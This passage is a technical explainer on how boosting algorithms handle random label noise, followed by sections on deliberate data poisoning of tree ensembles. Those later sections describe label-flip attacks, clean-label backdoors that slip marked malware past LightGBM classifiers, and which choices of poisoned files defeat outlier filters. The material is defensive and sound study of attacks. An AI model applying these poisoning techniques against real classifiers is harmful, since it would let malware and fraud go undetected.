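The theorem applies to boosters that use a convex loss that never rises with the margin, has a continuous slope that is negative at zero, and approaches zero for large margins. AdaBoost, LogitBoost and MadaBoost all use such losses, although Long and Servedio caution that some original versions choose their step sizes slightly differently from the booster in the proof. For any such loss and any flip rate above zero and below one half, there is a dataset of four examples that the booster can learn perfectly from clean labels. When labels are flipped at that rate, the booster gets two of the four wrong, which is no better than guessing.

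The dataset depends on the loss and the flip rate, so the theorem does not provide one dataset that defeats every booster. More data would not help, because in the proof the booster already trains on every example, with labels flipped in exactly the stated proportion.

### Four examples that defeat AdaBoost's loss

The booster has two fixed weak learners. The first outputs an example's first feature and the second outputs its second feature. Both features lie between −1 and 1, and the size of an output expresses confidence. The ensemble's score is $\alpha_1 x_1 + \alpha_2 x_2$, where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the vote weights. The sample contains:

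- one "large-margin" example at $(1, 0)$
- two copies of a "penaliser" at $(g, -g)$
- one "puller" at $(g, 5g)$

Here $g$ is a small positive number, and all four true labels are positive. The first weak learner alone classifies every example correctly, because the first feature is always positive.

At a flip rate of 10%, ten copies of the sample contain nine positive versions and one negative version of each example. Under exponential loss, the ten versions of an example with score $s$ have a total loss of $9e^{-s} + e^{s}$. This is lowest at $s = \frac{1}{2}\ln 9 \approx 1.10$, so ideally all four examples would score 1.10.

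The two weak learners cannot produce it. With $g = 0.041$, the first weak learner's output on the large-margin example is about 24 times its output on the others. Raising the penalisers' scores to 1.10 with the first weak learner alone would take a vote weight of about 27, and the flipped copy of the large-margin example would add hundreds of billions to the loss. That flipped copy keeps $\alpha_1$ close to 1.2, which leaves the other three examples with scores of about 0.05.

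Only the second weak learner can reduce their loss much further. Each unit of $\alpha_2$ raises the puller's score by $5g$ and lowers each penaliser's by $g$. At first the puller outweighs the two penalisers by 5 to 2, so $\alpha_2$ goes up. As the puller's score rises, its pull weakens and the penalisers' pull grows. The two balance at about $\alpha_1 = 1.24$ and $\alpha_2 = 2.48$, where the penalisers have negative scores.

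We can confirm that this is the minimum from the gradients. An example's contribution to each gradient is the slope of its total loss, $e^{s} - 9e^{-s}$, multiplied by its features.

| Example | Score | Slope of its loss | Contribution to the gradient for $\alpha_1$ | Contribution to the gradient for $\alpha_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin | 1.24 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Two penalisers | −0.05 each | −8.52 each | −0.70 | 0.70 |
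| Puller | 0.56 | −3.41 | −0.14 | −0.70 |
| Sum | | | 0 | 0 |

Both gradients are zero, and because the loss is convex, no other pair of vote weights gives a lower loss. The booster therefore misclassifies both penalisers, which are half of the sample. The average loss at the minimum is 0.845, while any vote weights that classify all four examples correctly have an average loss of at least 0.851.

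For exponential loss at 10% flips, the failure occurs for every $g$ below about 0.073, so $g$ does not have to be finely tuned. The failure also occurs without exponential weights. On the same sample, again with $g = 0.041$, the logistic loss has its minimum near $(2.77, 4.38)$, where the penalisers score −0.07. In their proof for a general loss, Long and Servedio look for the same balance by fixing the ratio of the vote weights so that the second gradient vanishes, then using continuity to show that some $g$ makes the first one vanish too.

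### Early stopping and limits on the votes

Two common ways to restrain a booster are to stop after a few rounds and to limit the total size of its vote weights. Long and Servedio show that neither removes the problem.

For early stopping, the sample is rotated around the origin. The minimum rotates with it, so a suitable angle puts it on one of the axes, where a single weak learner can reach it. With exponential loss and 10% of labels flipped, this works for a $g$ of about 0.070. The two weak learners then give the following outputs.

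| | Large-margin | Each penaliser | Puller | Total over the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak learner A | 0.68 | −0.003 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Weak learner B | 0.73 | 0.10 | −0.19 | 0.74 |

In the first round the booster picks A, which has the larger total, and gives it a vote weight of about 1.93. That is already the global minimum, so stopping at any later round gives the same classifier, which is wrong about both penalisers. A nearly equal mix of A and B would have been right about all four examples. Early stopping therefore isn't guaranteed to work in general, but this result doesn't establish how much it helps on ordinary data.

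The second restraint is an L1 bound, which keeps the sum of the absolute vote weights below a constant $C$. The proof uses two positive examples, one at $(2g, -g)$ with slightly more than half the weight and one at $(-g, 2g)$ with the rest. Equal votes classify both correctly. If $g is tiny compared with $1/C$, however, every possible score is close to zero, where the loss is almost a straight line. Raising a score that is already positive then reduces the loss about as much as correcting a negative one. The booster therefore gives all the vote weight it is allowed to the first weak learner, which classifies the heavier example correctly and the other incorrectly.

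The flips contribute very little to this second failure, because the bound is so tight that the booster would make the same mistake on clean labels. The proof also assumes that $C$ is fixed before anyone sees the data, whereas practitioners normally tune such limits on a validation set. Long and Servedio suspect that tuning would not help, but they did not prove it.

### The experiment with binary weak learners

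Weak learners that output only +1 or −1 cannot be 24 times as confident about one example as about another, so the proof does not cover them. Long and Servedio tested this case by experiment. They generated 100 datasets of 4,000 examples with 21 features, each feature being +1 or −1 and serving as a weak learner. The true label $y$ was random, and the examples came in three groups:

- 1,000 large-margin examples, in which all 21 features equal $y$
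- 1,000 pullers, in which the first 11 features equal $y$ and the last 10 equal $-y$
- 2,000 penalisers, in which 5 of the first 11 features and 6 of the last 10 equal $y$

A majority vote of all 21 features classifies every example correctly, though by only 11 votes to 10 for the pullers and penalisers. A vote of the first 11 features classifies the pullers correctly by a wider margin but gets every penaliser wrong. The researchers then flipped each label with 10% probability and ran three boosters for 100 rounds. The average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost.

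Long and Servedio do not say whether they counted these errors against the flipped labels or the true ones. If they used the flipped labels, the perfect majority vote would have an error of about 10%, and the three results would correspond to true error rates of very roughly 29%, 25% and 21%. Either way, all three boosters did much worse than the majority vote, which was available to them. Their order fits the idea that label errors do less harm when the loss grows more slowly, but the boosters differed much less from one another than from the majority vote.

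### Why richer models escape

All this is compatible with several theorems showing that boosting is consistent, meaning that with enough data its error approaches the lowest that any classifier could achieve, even when labels are noisy. The proofs typically assume that combinations of the weak learners can bring the loss as low as any function could. That assumption fails in the four-example sample, so the theorems do not apply. A function free to give each example any score would choose 1.10 for all of them, at an average loss of 0.6, while the best combination of the two weak learners reaches only 0.845. Long and Servedio describe the booster as forced to choose between many errors with small losses and a few with large ones, whereas an unrestricted function can give every error an equally small loss.

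In *What killed the Convex Booster?*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) use this observation to argue that the literature was wrong to blame the theorem's result on convex losses or boosting itself. They attribute it to the model, a linear combination of a few fixed weak learners. To show this, they built ModaBoost, an algorithm that corrects the scores only in a chosen region of the data in each round. ModaBoost learns a linear combination if the region is always the whole dataset, and grows a decision tree if the region is a leaf. The model can therefore change while the loss and the general procedure stay the same.

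On Long and Servedio's data, the linear version fails and the tree version reaches the best possible predictor in one step. At a flip rate of 10%, the root of a tree, before any split, holds examples whose labels are 90% positive, so its best prediction is a 90% probability of "positive" for all of them, which is exactly right. Mansour and colleagues got the same result with nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict from the most similar training examples. In small experiments with four losses, linear combinations fell to 50% accuracy once $g$ was below a threshold, usually within a few rounds, while trees and nearest neighbours always reached the best predictor. The linear model failed even with the one loss that treated the two classes differently.

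Solving the sample at the root is easy because every true label is positive, so a constant prediction is enough. The sample becomes harder if half of the rows are replaced by their mirror images, with the features and the label reversed. Every margin stays the same, so nothing changes for the linear combination, but a constant prediction is now useless. A tree needs only one split, on whether the first feature is above zero, and 90% of the labels in each leaf are then correct.

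The more general argument for trees is that random flips don't change the expected majority in a leaf. If a share $p$ of the examples in a leaf is truly positive, flips at rate $\eta < 1/2$ change the expected share of positive labels to $\eta + (1-2\eta)p$. At 10% flips, a share of 70% becomes 66%, and 30% becomes 34%. The share moves towards one half but never crosses it, so the leaf's prediction keeps its sign if the leaf has enough data. With 10% flips, a leaf of five truly positive examples ends up with mostly wrong labels a little less than 1% of the time. In a leaf with a single example, the label is wrong 10% of the time.

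The published version, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2023), states that neither the losses nor the algorithms are to blame. This is too strong, because the failure requires the loss, the algorithm and the linear model together, and changing the loss can also avoid it. In the earlier version, Mansour and colleagues accept that someone who must keep a linear model, perhaps for its simplicity, may have to give up a convex loss. The two sides' mathematical results are compatible. Long and Servedio had already pointed out that other kinds of boosters tolerate flipped labels and that boosting with rich weak learners is consistent.

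### What this means for GBDT

The theorem covers the logistic loss, which GBDT classifiers usually minimise, but a GBDT fits a new tree in every round and can divide the data in many ways. If the trees are deep enough to separate groups that need different scores, the theorem's obstacle disappears. A GBDT made only of stumps is more vulnerable. On the 21-feature data, each stump adds a constant and a multiple of one feature, so the ensemble is still a linear combination of the features, as LogitBoost's was. Very shallow trees therefore do not protect against label noise, even though they are less able to memorise individual errors.

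Experiments with deeper trees show a different pattern from the theorem's. In *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise*, Eisenbürger, Otten and colleagues (2024) trained XGBoost with its default depth of six on Covertype, which has 581,012 rows in seven classes. They corrupted training labels either symmetrically, with all wrong classes equally likely, or in pairs, where one class tends to be mistaken for a particular other class. They compared the model's predictions with both the true and the corrupted labels over 100 rounds.

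At first the model mostly predicted the true class, and it adapted to the wrong labels only gradually. Its predictions became as likely to match the wrong label as the true one after about 60 rounds with 10% pair noise and about 95 rounds with symmetric noise. Accuracy on clean test labels fell as training went on, much faster with pair noise. Eisenbürger and colleagues conclude that GBDTs are naturally robust to label noise, especially symmetric noise.

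Their evidence supports this for the early rounds, but the later decline shows that a GBDT can still learn wrong labels. The theorem's boosters fail because a linear model cannot give each group of examples the right score. Deep trees can fail for nearly the opposite reason, by fitting individual errors, as earlier examples showed. The useful questions for a GBDT are therefore how large its leaves are, how many rounds to run and whether the errors are really random. The theorem does not give an expected error rate for a GBDT on ordinary tabular data.

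### Changing the loss

The theorem also does not apply to a linear model trained with a loss outside its definition. The simplest such loss is the unhinged loss, $1 - z$, which van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) proposed in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*. It is convex, but it keeps falling below zero as the margin grows instead of levelling off.

Flips barely affect it. At flip rate $\eta$, the expected loss of an example with true margin $z$ is

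$$(1-\eta)(1-z) + \eta(1+z) = 1 - (1-2\eta)z.$$

With 10% of labels flipped, the expected value of the loss $1 - z$ is $1 - 0.8z$. The slope shrinks equally for every example, so the best vote weights are the same as without flips. Because the loss has no lower limit, training also needs a bound on the size of the vote weights. On the original four-example sample, training with this loss gives all four examples positive scores.

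The guarantee is only that flips make the classifier no worse than it would have been without them. Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, found data on which the classifier does badly even with no flipped labels. A quarter of the weight is on $(1, 0)$, a quarter on $(g, \sqrt{1-g^2})$ and half on $(g, -2g)$, all with positive labels. The first feature alone again classifies everything correctly. Minimising the unhinged loss gives votes in the direction of the average example, which for $g = 0.05$ is about $(0.29, 0.20)$. The third example then has a score of −0.006, so the classifier gets half of the data wrong.

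The loss also removes the reweighting that makes boosting work. Its slope is the same at every margin, so misclassified examples never gain weight. The weak learner therefore gets the same problem in every round and can keep returning the same answer. Results on natural data are better, and Long and Servedio cite work in which minimising this loss gave reasonable accuracy.

Van Rooyen and colleagues also show that strong L2 regularisation, a heavy penalty on the squared vote weights, makes most standard losses behave like the unhinged loss. Like a tight L1 bound, it keeps scores near zero, where the losses are almost straight lines. The resulting classifier is insensitive to label flips but is still wrong on unfavourable data, so this result is consistent with the failure of the L1 bound.

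Mazuelas and Álvarez (2025), in *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*, similarly criticise several flip-resistant losses, including the unhinged one, because their accuracy can be poor even without noise. Their method, RMBoost, instead minimises the worst error probability over all data distributions on which each weak learner agrees with the labels about as often as it did in training. In practice, it maximises the average margin minus a penalty on the vote weights, and keeps every score between −½ and ½ so that a few easy examples cannot make up for many neglected ones. Their bound on the extra error holds for any pattern of label errors, including deliberate ones, and grows with the overall share of wrong labels. It also grows with the distance between the learned vote weights and those that clean, unlimited data would give, so it can be loose. The theorem also does not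 apply to boosters with non-convex losses, which eventually stop increasing the penalty on a badly misclassified example.

### Boosters that route examples

Another family of boosters provably tolerates random label flips by building a branching program instead of a weighted sum. A branching program is like a decision tree, except that separate branches can merge again. *Boosting in the Presence of Noise*, by Kalai and Servedio, adapts a branching-program booster by Yishay Mansour and David McAllester.

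1. Start with all examples in one leaf.
2. For each leaf, train a weak learner on a version of its examples rebalanced to be half positive and half negative.
3. Split the leaf whose split most reduces the uncertainty about the labels.
4. Merge leaves with similar shares of positives if this costs much less than the split gained.
5. Repeat until the error is low enough.

The rebalancing forces the weak learner to find a useful pattern, since always predicting the more common class would be right only half the time. Apart from this step, an example's own label has little effect on how the booster treats it, because its path depends on what the weak learners predict from its features. AdaBoost, by contrast, can multiply a mislabeled example's weight again and again.

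Rebalancing needs a correction when labels are noisy. Take a leaf of 1,000 transactions, 300 of them frauds, with 10% of the labels flipped. Discarding two thirds of the rows labelled "legitimate" leaves, on average, 280 true frauds and 280 truly legitimate payments, but 70 of the legitimate payments have the wrong label, against only 10 of the frauds. Kalai and Servedio therefore flip about 18% of the "fraud" labels on purpose. This leaves about 21% of the labels wrong in both classes, which is ordinary random noise at a higher rate. A weak learner that tolerates random flips can work with it, and the finished program's error can get as close as desired to the original flip rate. The algorithm needs that rate as an input, or has to try a series of guesses.

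*Martingale Boosting* (Long and Servedio, 2008) reaches the same guarantee with a simpler structure. In each round, it groups examples by how many positive predictions they have received so far and trains a separate weak learner for each group. Changing an example's label does not change its path through these groups. If every weak learner beats chance by $\gamma$ on positives and on negatives, a positive example takes a random walk that drifts towards "positive", and a negative one drifts the other way. After $T$ rounds without noise, the majority vote along an example's path is wrong with probability at most $e^{-\gamma^2 T/2}$.

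This approach needs many weak learners. With $\gamma = 0.1$, bringing this bound below 1% takes 922 rounds and more than 425,000 weak learners, whereas AdaBoost needs only 231 weak learners to bring its bound on training error below 1%. Long and Servedio's *Adaptive Martingale Boosting* describes a later version that needs fewer because it takes larger steps when the weak learners are better and stops processing examples that have drifted far to one side. Branching programs also divide the training data among many groups, so Long and Servedio expect them to suit problems with plentiful data.

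A guarantee of error close to the flip rate is weak when one class is rare. If 1% of a bank's transactions are frauds and 2% of the labels flip, a booster with an ordinary weak learner is guaranteed an error of just over 2%, while labelling every transaction "legitimate" gives an error of 1%. Only about a third of the rows labelled "fraud" are real frauds, so even a sample of only those rows is mostly legitimate, and a weak learner can predict "legitimate" for everything without breaking its own guarantee. Kalai and Servedio proved that, if one-way functions exist, no efficient booster that uses the weak learner only through its predictions can get below the flip rate in general. Their algorithm can reach any accuracy with a stronger weak learner, whose predictions always have some minimum covariance with the true labels.

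## What a deliberate attacker can do

Random flips do limited harm in large leaves because they spread out. If 1% of the labels in a table of 100,000 transactions flip at random, a leaf of 200 frauds gets about two wrong labels and still predicts fraud. An attacker with the same 1,000 flips can make that leaf predict "legitimate" by putting 150 of them there, which leaves 850 for other leaves. The share of bad rows is a poor guide to the damage unless we also know who chose them and why.

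### Stating a threat

A threat statement describes an attacker precisely enough to test a model against. It answers four questions:

- What can the attacker change: labels, features or both, and in existing rows or only in new ones?
- How many rows can the attacker reach?
- What does the attacker know about the training data, the features and the model?
- What does the attacker want the finished model to do?

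One statement for the bank might describe a fraudster who can make 300 real purchases a month, cannot choose their labels, knows roughly which features the bank records, and wants later thefts at one shop to go undetected. Another might describe an employee who can relabel any of 2,000 closed disputes and wants the same result. Limiting how many training rows come from any one card would hinder the fraudster but not the employee. The bank would need a second reviewer to check the employee's changes.

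Researchers call an attack on overall accuracy an availability attack. The bank can detect one by scoring the model on trusted data, but this test would not reveal a backdoor.

Checking labels doesn't always help either, because in a clean-label attack the attacker supplies rows that someone else labels correctly. The fraudster's 300 purchases are legitimate, so an audit of their labels would find nothing wrong.

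### Attacks on overall accuracy

*Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) studies a white-box attacker, who knows the data, the algorithm and its settings. The attacker may flip up to 10% of the training labels, all in one class, and wants the lowest possible accuracy. Trying every combination is infeasible, since there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose just 10 examples out of 1,000. A greedy attacker instead retrains the model once for each possible flip, keeps the most damaging flip and repeats. Choosing 500 flips among 5,000 examples this way can still take 2.5 million retrainings.

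The Timber attack makes each retraining faster. Flipping a single label rarely changes the splits near the top of a tree, where many examples determine the choice. Timber identifies which splits a flip could change and regrows only the branch below the first of them. This made the search for labels to flip two to six times faster on two of the four test datasets.

The method extends to random forests, because a forest trains its trees independently. With 10% of labels flipped, Timber reduced the F1 scores of small forests from between 0.88 and 0.98 to between 0.39 and 0.72. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of positives a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right.)

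Regrowing only the affected branch does not work for GBDT, where the cascade effect means that one flipped label can change every later tree, including its splits. By the 40th tree, for example, the flip has already altered the gradients through the first 39, so the attacker would be fitting the regrown branch to different gradients. Each candidate flip therefore requires retraining the whole ensemble. If each retraining takes one second, the 2.5 million retrainings take 29 days on one machine.

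The dependence between trees slows one kind of search for damaging label flips, but this does not show that GBDT is safe. An attacker can rent more machines and does not need to find the most damaging set of flips, only a damaging one. The attacker could also use less computation by choosing flips that damage a random forest trained on the same data, or by using influence estimates such as the shortcut of Brophy and colleagues. The dependence between trees may also spread the damage. Calzavara and colleagues did not attack GBDT models, so their results do not show how much accuracy a GBDT model would lose.

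Some attacks skip the search. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes an attempt to cause general errors in a LightGBM malware classifier by reusing files that other programs had altered to fool malware detectors. The damage varied greatly depending on which program had altered the files, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that a model is robust.

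### Backdoors in malware classifiers

Security companies train malware classifiers partly on files that strangers upload to shared platforms, where antivirus engines label them. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who uploads harmless programs that all contain a chosen pattern. The engines correctly label them harmless, and the classifier learns to treat the pattern as a sign of safety. The attacker then puts the same pattern into malware.

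The LightGBM model in the experiment had 100 trees and was trained on 600,000 labelled Windows programs and tested on another 200,000. With 6,000 poisoned training files (1%), the model missed over 97% of the malware that a clean model had caught, once the pattern was added to that malware. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. Even with 1,500 poisoned files, the best attack got more than half of the malware carrying the pattern past the model.

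Keeping the model secret gave little protection. An attacker with a fifth of the training data did almost as well as one with all of it. A pattern designed on a neural network still reduced LightGBM's detection of marked malware by about 82%.

Having to produce working programs was a bigger handicap. The attacker with the 97% success rate could set any feature to any value found in harmless training files, but a tool for modifying real programs could control only 17 of the 2,351 features. With those 17 features and 1% poison, the two strongest attacks got 41% and 44% of marked malware past the model. Using 2% poison restored roughly the original success rate.

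Severi and colleagues tested three defences against this weaker attacker. Before retraining, each removes suspicious files from those labelled harmless. One looks for tight clusters of files (HDBSCAN), one removes the 15% of files that score highest along the main direction in which the data vary (spectral signatures), and one looks for unusual files (Isolation Forest). The table groups the two strongest attacks, which use conspicuous patterns, separately from a "blended" attack, whose pattern already occurs in many genuine files.

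| Defence | Poison removed, conspicuous attacks | Marked malware missed afterwards | Poison removed, blended attack | Marked malware missed afterwards | Genuine harmless files removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41–44% | – | 17% | – |
| HDBSCAN | 3,372–3,825 | 26–29% | 1,607 | 16% | 93,430–115,282 |
| Spectral signatures | 961–962 | 29–33% | 328 | 21% | about 45,000 |
| Isolation Forest | all 6,000 | 1% | 204 | 16% | 8,927–11,480 |

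Isolation Forest was clearly the best of the three defences, but it depended on the researchers limiting it to the 32 most important features, which they identified using 120,000 trusted files. With all the features, it found only 60 to 70 of the 6,000 poisoned files. HDBSCAN discarded about a third of the genuine harmless files and still left many poisoned ones. None of the defences did much against the blended attack, and after filtering with spectral signatures, the retrained model missed slightly more malware than before.

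The blended attack was also the weakest, but a recent test suggests that an attack can be both stealthy and effective. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) attacked LightGBM with 1% poison, using a 2018 edition of the same dataset and newer files from 2024. On the 2018 data, the blended attack succeeded on 47% of marked malware when the poisoned files were randomly selected harmless programs. When they were harmless programs that already resembled malware, it succeeded on 87%, and Isolation Forest found none of the poison.

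On the 2024 files, most of the attacks succeeded 7% to 17% of the time when they poisoned randomly selected programs, while the strongest attack reached 99% when it poisoned malware-like programs. The choice of programs to poison therefore mattered more than the age of the data. Utomo and colleagues changed feature values without building working programs, so their success rates are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve.

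A scan that finds no outliers is weak evidence that data is clean. Defenders benefit more from knowing where each harmless file came from and keeping a trusted set that outsiders cannot add to. In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024), Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues later proposed a defence that clusters the data on selected features and isolates suspicious clusters step by step. They report that it mitigates clean-label attacks on malware and network-traffic classifiers, including boosted ones, while keeping the models useful.

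### Backdoors in insurance and card data

An attacker can change less in tables of customer records than in program files, because a person's age or home city is hard to fake. *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (Kühlem, Otten and colleagues, 2024) compares LightGBM models with neural networks on two insurance tasks and reports opposite results.

The first task was to predict health insurance claim amounts from 11,123 training records. Adding one false record with a low claim roughly halved both models' predictions for that record. Adding a few more also lowered predictions for other customers who shared the chosen features. Overall error barely changed, so a routine accuracy check would not have detected the attack on either model.

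The second task was to detect fraudulent car insurance claims, with 12,335 training records. The attacker usually had to plant more than 200 identical records to make the model accept the planted case. When the planted records shared only the pattern, all three attacks on the GBDT failed, even with 1,000 records added. One of the three had some effect on the neural network, but not reliably.

Kühlem and colleagues suggest that the health models were more vulnerable because they were more complex and their data had influential features with rare values. The settings of the GBDT models are consistent with this explanation. Each leaf of the fraud model needed at least 170 records, compared with 27 for the health model, so a small group of planted records could not form a leaf on its own. The fraud model also gave each fraud about 60 times the weight of a legitimate claim, so 200 planted "legitimate"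 records weighed about as much as three frauds. This weighting also increased false positives, and the model flagged 639 of the 1,450 legitimate claims in the test set.

Further tests support the complexity explanation, at least for GBDT. Cutting the maximum number of leaves per tree from 41 to 10 made the health model more resistant. In the fraud model, raising the maximum from 52 to 150 made no notable difference, probably because other settings still limited the trees. A version with more trees, up to 500 leaves per tree and a minimum of 20 records per leaf was far easier to attack.

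The comparison gives no general reason to choose a boosting ensemble over a neural network, or the reverse. The two were about equally vulnerable on health claims, and the neural network was slightly more vulnerable on fraud. On malware, Severi and colleagues found LightGBM generally easier to poison than their neural network.

Dropping duplicates would stop an attack that repeats one record. Removing features that add little accuracy leaves an attacker fewer features in which to hide a pattern. Merging rare categories may also help, since the most successful fraud attack relied on "Mecedes", a misspelt car make that appeared only three times in the training data.

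An attacker who can write to the whole table is much more dangerous. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) assumed an attacker with full access to the training data and control of the labels, which a participant in a shared training scheme might have over its own records. They altered 1% of the rows in five tables, using a pattern designed on a neural network, and then trained XGBoost on the altered tables. The attack succeeded on 94% to 100% of inputs carrying the pattern, and accuracy on ordinary inputs was about the same as for a clean model. An attacker with write access hardly needs a sophisticated method, since an older, simpler attack also succeeded more than 99.7% of the time on XGBoost in all five tables, with 2% of rows altered.

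One of the five tables held card transactions, of which only 0.2% were frauds. Altering 1% of its rows means altering five times as many rows as there are frauds, so the attack is large relative to the class that matters. Accuracy stayed at 99.96%, but this is less reassuring than it looks, because a model that never flagged anything would score 99.8%. A bank should check the share of frauds caught, both overall and within small groups of transactions.

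### Proofs for single trees

A proof can cover every attack within a stated limit, while experiments like these cover only the attacks someone tried. In *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019) call a prediction robust if it would be the same for every training set the attacker could have started from. If an attacker may have added up to $n$ examples, those training sets are the current one and every version of it with up to $n$ examples removed.

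Their small example has 13 points, each with one number and a colour, black or white. A tree with one split sends numbers up to 10 to the left, where seven of the nine points are white. Checking directly whether the tree would still classify the number 5 as white if up to two points were planted means training 92 trees, one for each way of removing up to two points. The proof uses counts instead. Removing any two points leaves this split among the best, and in the worst case for the left leaf both removed points are white, which leaves five white out of seven, so 5 is always classified as white.

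Their tool, Antidote, does the same with ranges of counts and scores along the path that one input takes through the tree. On images of handwritten ones and sevens, with 13,007 training examples and trees of depth two, it proved 38 of 100 test predictions robust to 64 planted examples. Each proof covered more than $10^{174}$ possible training sets and took about 13 minutes on average.

The other 62 predictions are not necessarily vulnerable, because Antidote can fail to prove that a robust prediction is robust. It also checks one prediction at a time and allows only for added examples, not altered labels. Its running time grows quickly with tree depth. On a black-and-white version of the images, the average rose from 0.3 seconds at depth one to 933 seconds at depth four. Extending the method to a booster would be harder, because after the first tree, the gradients that the next tree fits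 depend on which examples the attacker planted.

### Voting among separately trained boosters

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes *Deep Partition Aggregation*, a method by Levine and Feizi that avoids having to trace the attack through the trees. It divides the training set into parts with no examples in common, trains one model on each part and takes a majority vote. Each model can be a complete GBDT. A planted example may ruin every tree in its own booster, but it does not affect the other boosters because they never train on it.

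Suppose 51 boosters vote 40 to 11 that a transaction is fraudulent. Each planted example can change at most one vote. Fourteen of them could at most reduce the result to 26 to 25, which is still a majority for fraud, while fifteen might reverse it. In general, if the winning side has $a$ votes and the other has $b$, then $n$ planted examples cannot change the result as long as

$$n < \frac{a-b}{2}.$$

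The bank can apply this to a model it has already trained on suspect data. If the vote is 40 to 11 and at most 14 training examples were planted, the vote would have gone the same way without them. The guarantee holds whatever the planted examples contain, including a backdoor, but it covers only the answer's stability, not its correctness.

The guarantee also depends on keeping the boosters separate. The rule that assigns a row to a part must use only that row's contents, for instance by turning them into a fixed number with a hash function. If the rule used the row's position in the file, one insertion could move every row after it into a different part. Training must be repeatable, with fixed random seeds. Choosing features or settings on the pooled data would break the guarantee, because one planted row could then affect all 51 boosters. Altering an existing row can move it to another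 part and so change two votes, which reduces the limit in the example from 14 to 7.

These limits are small compared with the attacks above. Even a unanimous vote of 51 boosters tolerates only 25 planted examples, while the malware attack used 6,000. Tolerating 6,000 would take more than 12,000 models, each trained on fewer than 50 of the 600,000 files. Whatever the table's size, each model must train on fewer than 50 rows to guarantee an answer when 1% of the rows are planted, or fewer than 500 when 0.1% are.

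Dividing the data this way lowers accuracy, because with 51 parts each booster learns from only about 2% of the rows. The vote recovers some of the loss, but it cannot recover a pattern that is missing from most of the boosters' training data. If a type of fraud appears in only 25 training rows, at most 25 boosters have an example of it, which is less than a majority. The method cannot avoid this, because the majority vote prevents any 25 rows from teaching the ensemble a pattern, whether they are planted or genuine. The loss of accuracy on rare frauds may be too large to justify using the method.

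Bagging relaxes the division by training each model on a random sample, so one example can help train several models. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) shows that this also gives guarantees. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) replaced the random sampling with a hash-based rule that limits how many models any one example can reach. They also calculated how many predictions in a whole test set a single attack could change. This matters to a bank because the 15 planted rows that reverse one decision may not reverse another.

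Calzavara and colleagues tested the hash-based version against their own label flips. It raised the F1 scores of the poisoned forests by 0.15 on average, but the scores remained 0.16 below those of forests trained on clean data. The score on one dataset recovered fully under one of the attacks, while the score on the worst dataset stayed 0.40 below its clean level.

Before it commits to voting, a bank can measure how much accuracy it would lose. It can train one booster on all the data and 51 on the separate parts, then compare the share of frauds each approach catches in a trusted test set. It should also count how many of the votes have a wide enough margin to withstand the number of planted rows in its threat statement. If few do, the bank would give up accuracy for a guarantee that rarely applies.

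## Choosing and testing a boosting algorithm

A bank that decides against voting still has to choose a single boosting algorithm. It can calculate how strongly each candidate responds to a label that contradicts the candidate's score. The resulting loss of accuracy depends on the bank's data, so the bank also needs to run experiments.

### How strongly each loss reacts to a mistake

How strongly an example affects the next weak learner depends on its weight in AdaBoost and on the size of its gradient in gradient boosting. Both are proportional to the steepness of the loss at the example's current margin. The table compares a badly misclassified example, at margin −5, with a correctly classified one at +2.

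| Loss at margin $z$ | Steepness at −5 | Steepness at +2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, $e^{-z}$ (AdaBoost) | 148.4 | 0.135 | 1,097 |
| Logistic, $\ln(1+e^{-z})$ (LogitBoost, most GBDT classifiers) | 0.993 | 0.119 | 8.3 |
| MadaBoost's loss | 1 | 0.135 | 7.4 |
| Quadratic, $(1-z)^2$ | 12 | 2, in the opposite direction | 6 |
| Unhinged, $1-z$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose 10 of 1,000 transactions are mislabeled and have margins of −5, while the other 990 have margins of +2. The ten mislabeled transactions have 92% of the total weight under exponential loss and 8% under logistic loss.

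The gap widens as the misclassified example's margin becomes more negative. At a margin of −10, its weight under exponential loss is more than 160,000 times that of the example at +2. Under logistic loss the ratio is still only 8.4, because the gradient's magnitude cannot exceed 1.

These ratios make AdaBoost look somewhat worse than it is, because the two losses use different scales. Logistic loss pushes the score towards the log-odds of the label, and exponential loss pushes it towards half the log-odds. A margin of −5 therefore means 99.3% confidence in the wrong label under logistic loss but 99.995% under exponential loss. If we compare examples with the same predicted probabilities, AdaBoost's ratio drops from 1,097 to 33, about four times the logistic ratio.

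Quadratic loss penalizes margins above 1, pushing them back down. Mazuelas and Álvarez point out that under quadratic or unhinged loss, even an example with a large positive margin can strongly affect training. A low ratio in the table is therefore not enough to recommend a loss. Some non-convex losses even give the badly misclassified example less weight than the correctly classified one.

### How far one leaf can move a score

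A leaf's correction can be large even when the gradients are bounded, because current GBDT libraries divide the sum of the gradients in the leaf by the sum of the second derivatives plus the penalty $\lambda$. The second derivatives are close to zero when the model is confident.

If the table lists a fraud as legitimate and the model correctly gives it a fraud probability of 0.99, its gradient is 0.99 and its second derivative is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. If it is alone in a leaf, the size of the leaf value is 0.99/0.0099 = 100 with no penalty and 0.99/1.0099 = 0.98 with a penalty of 1.

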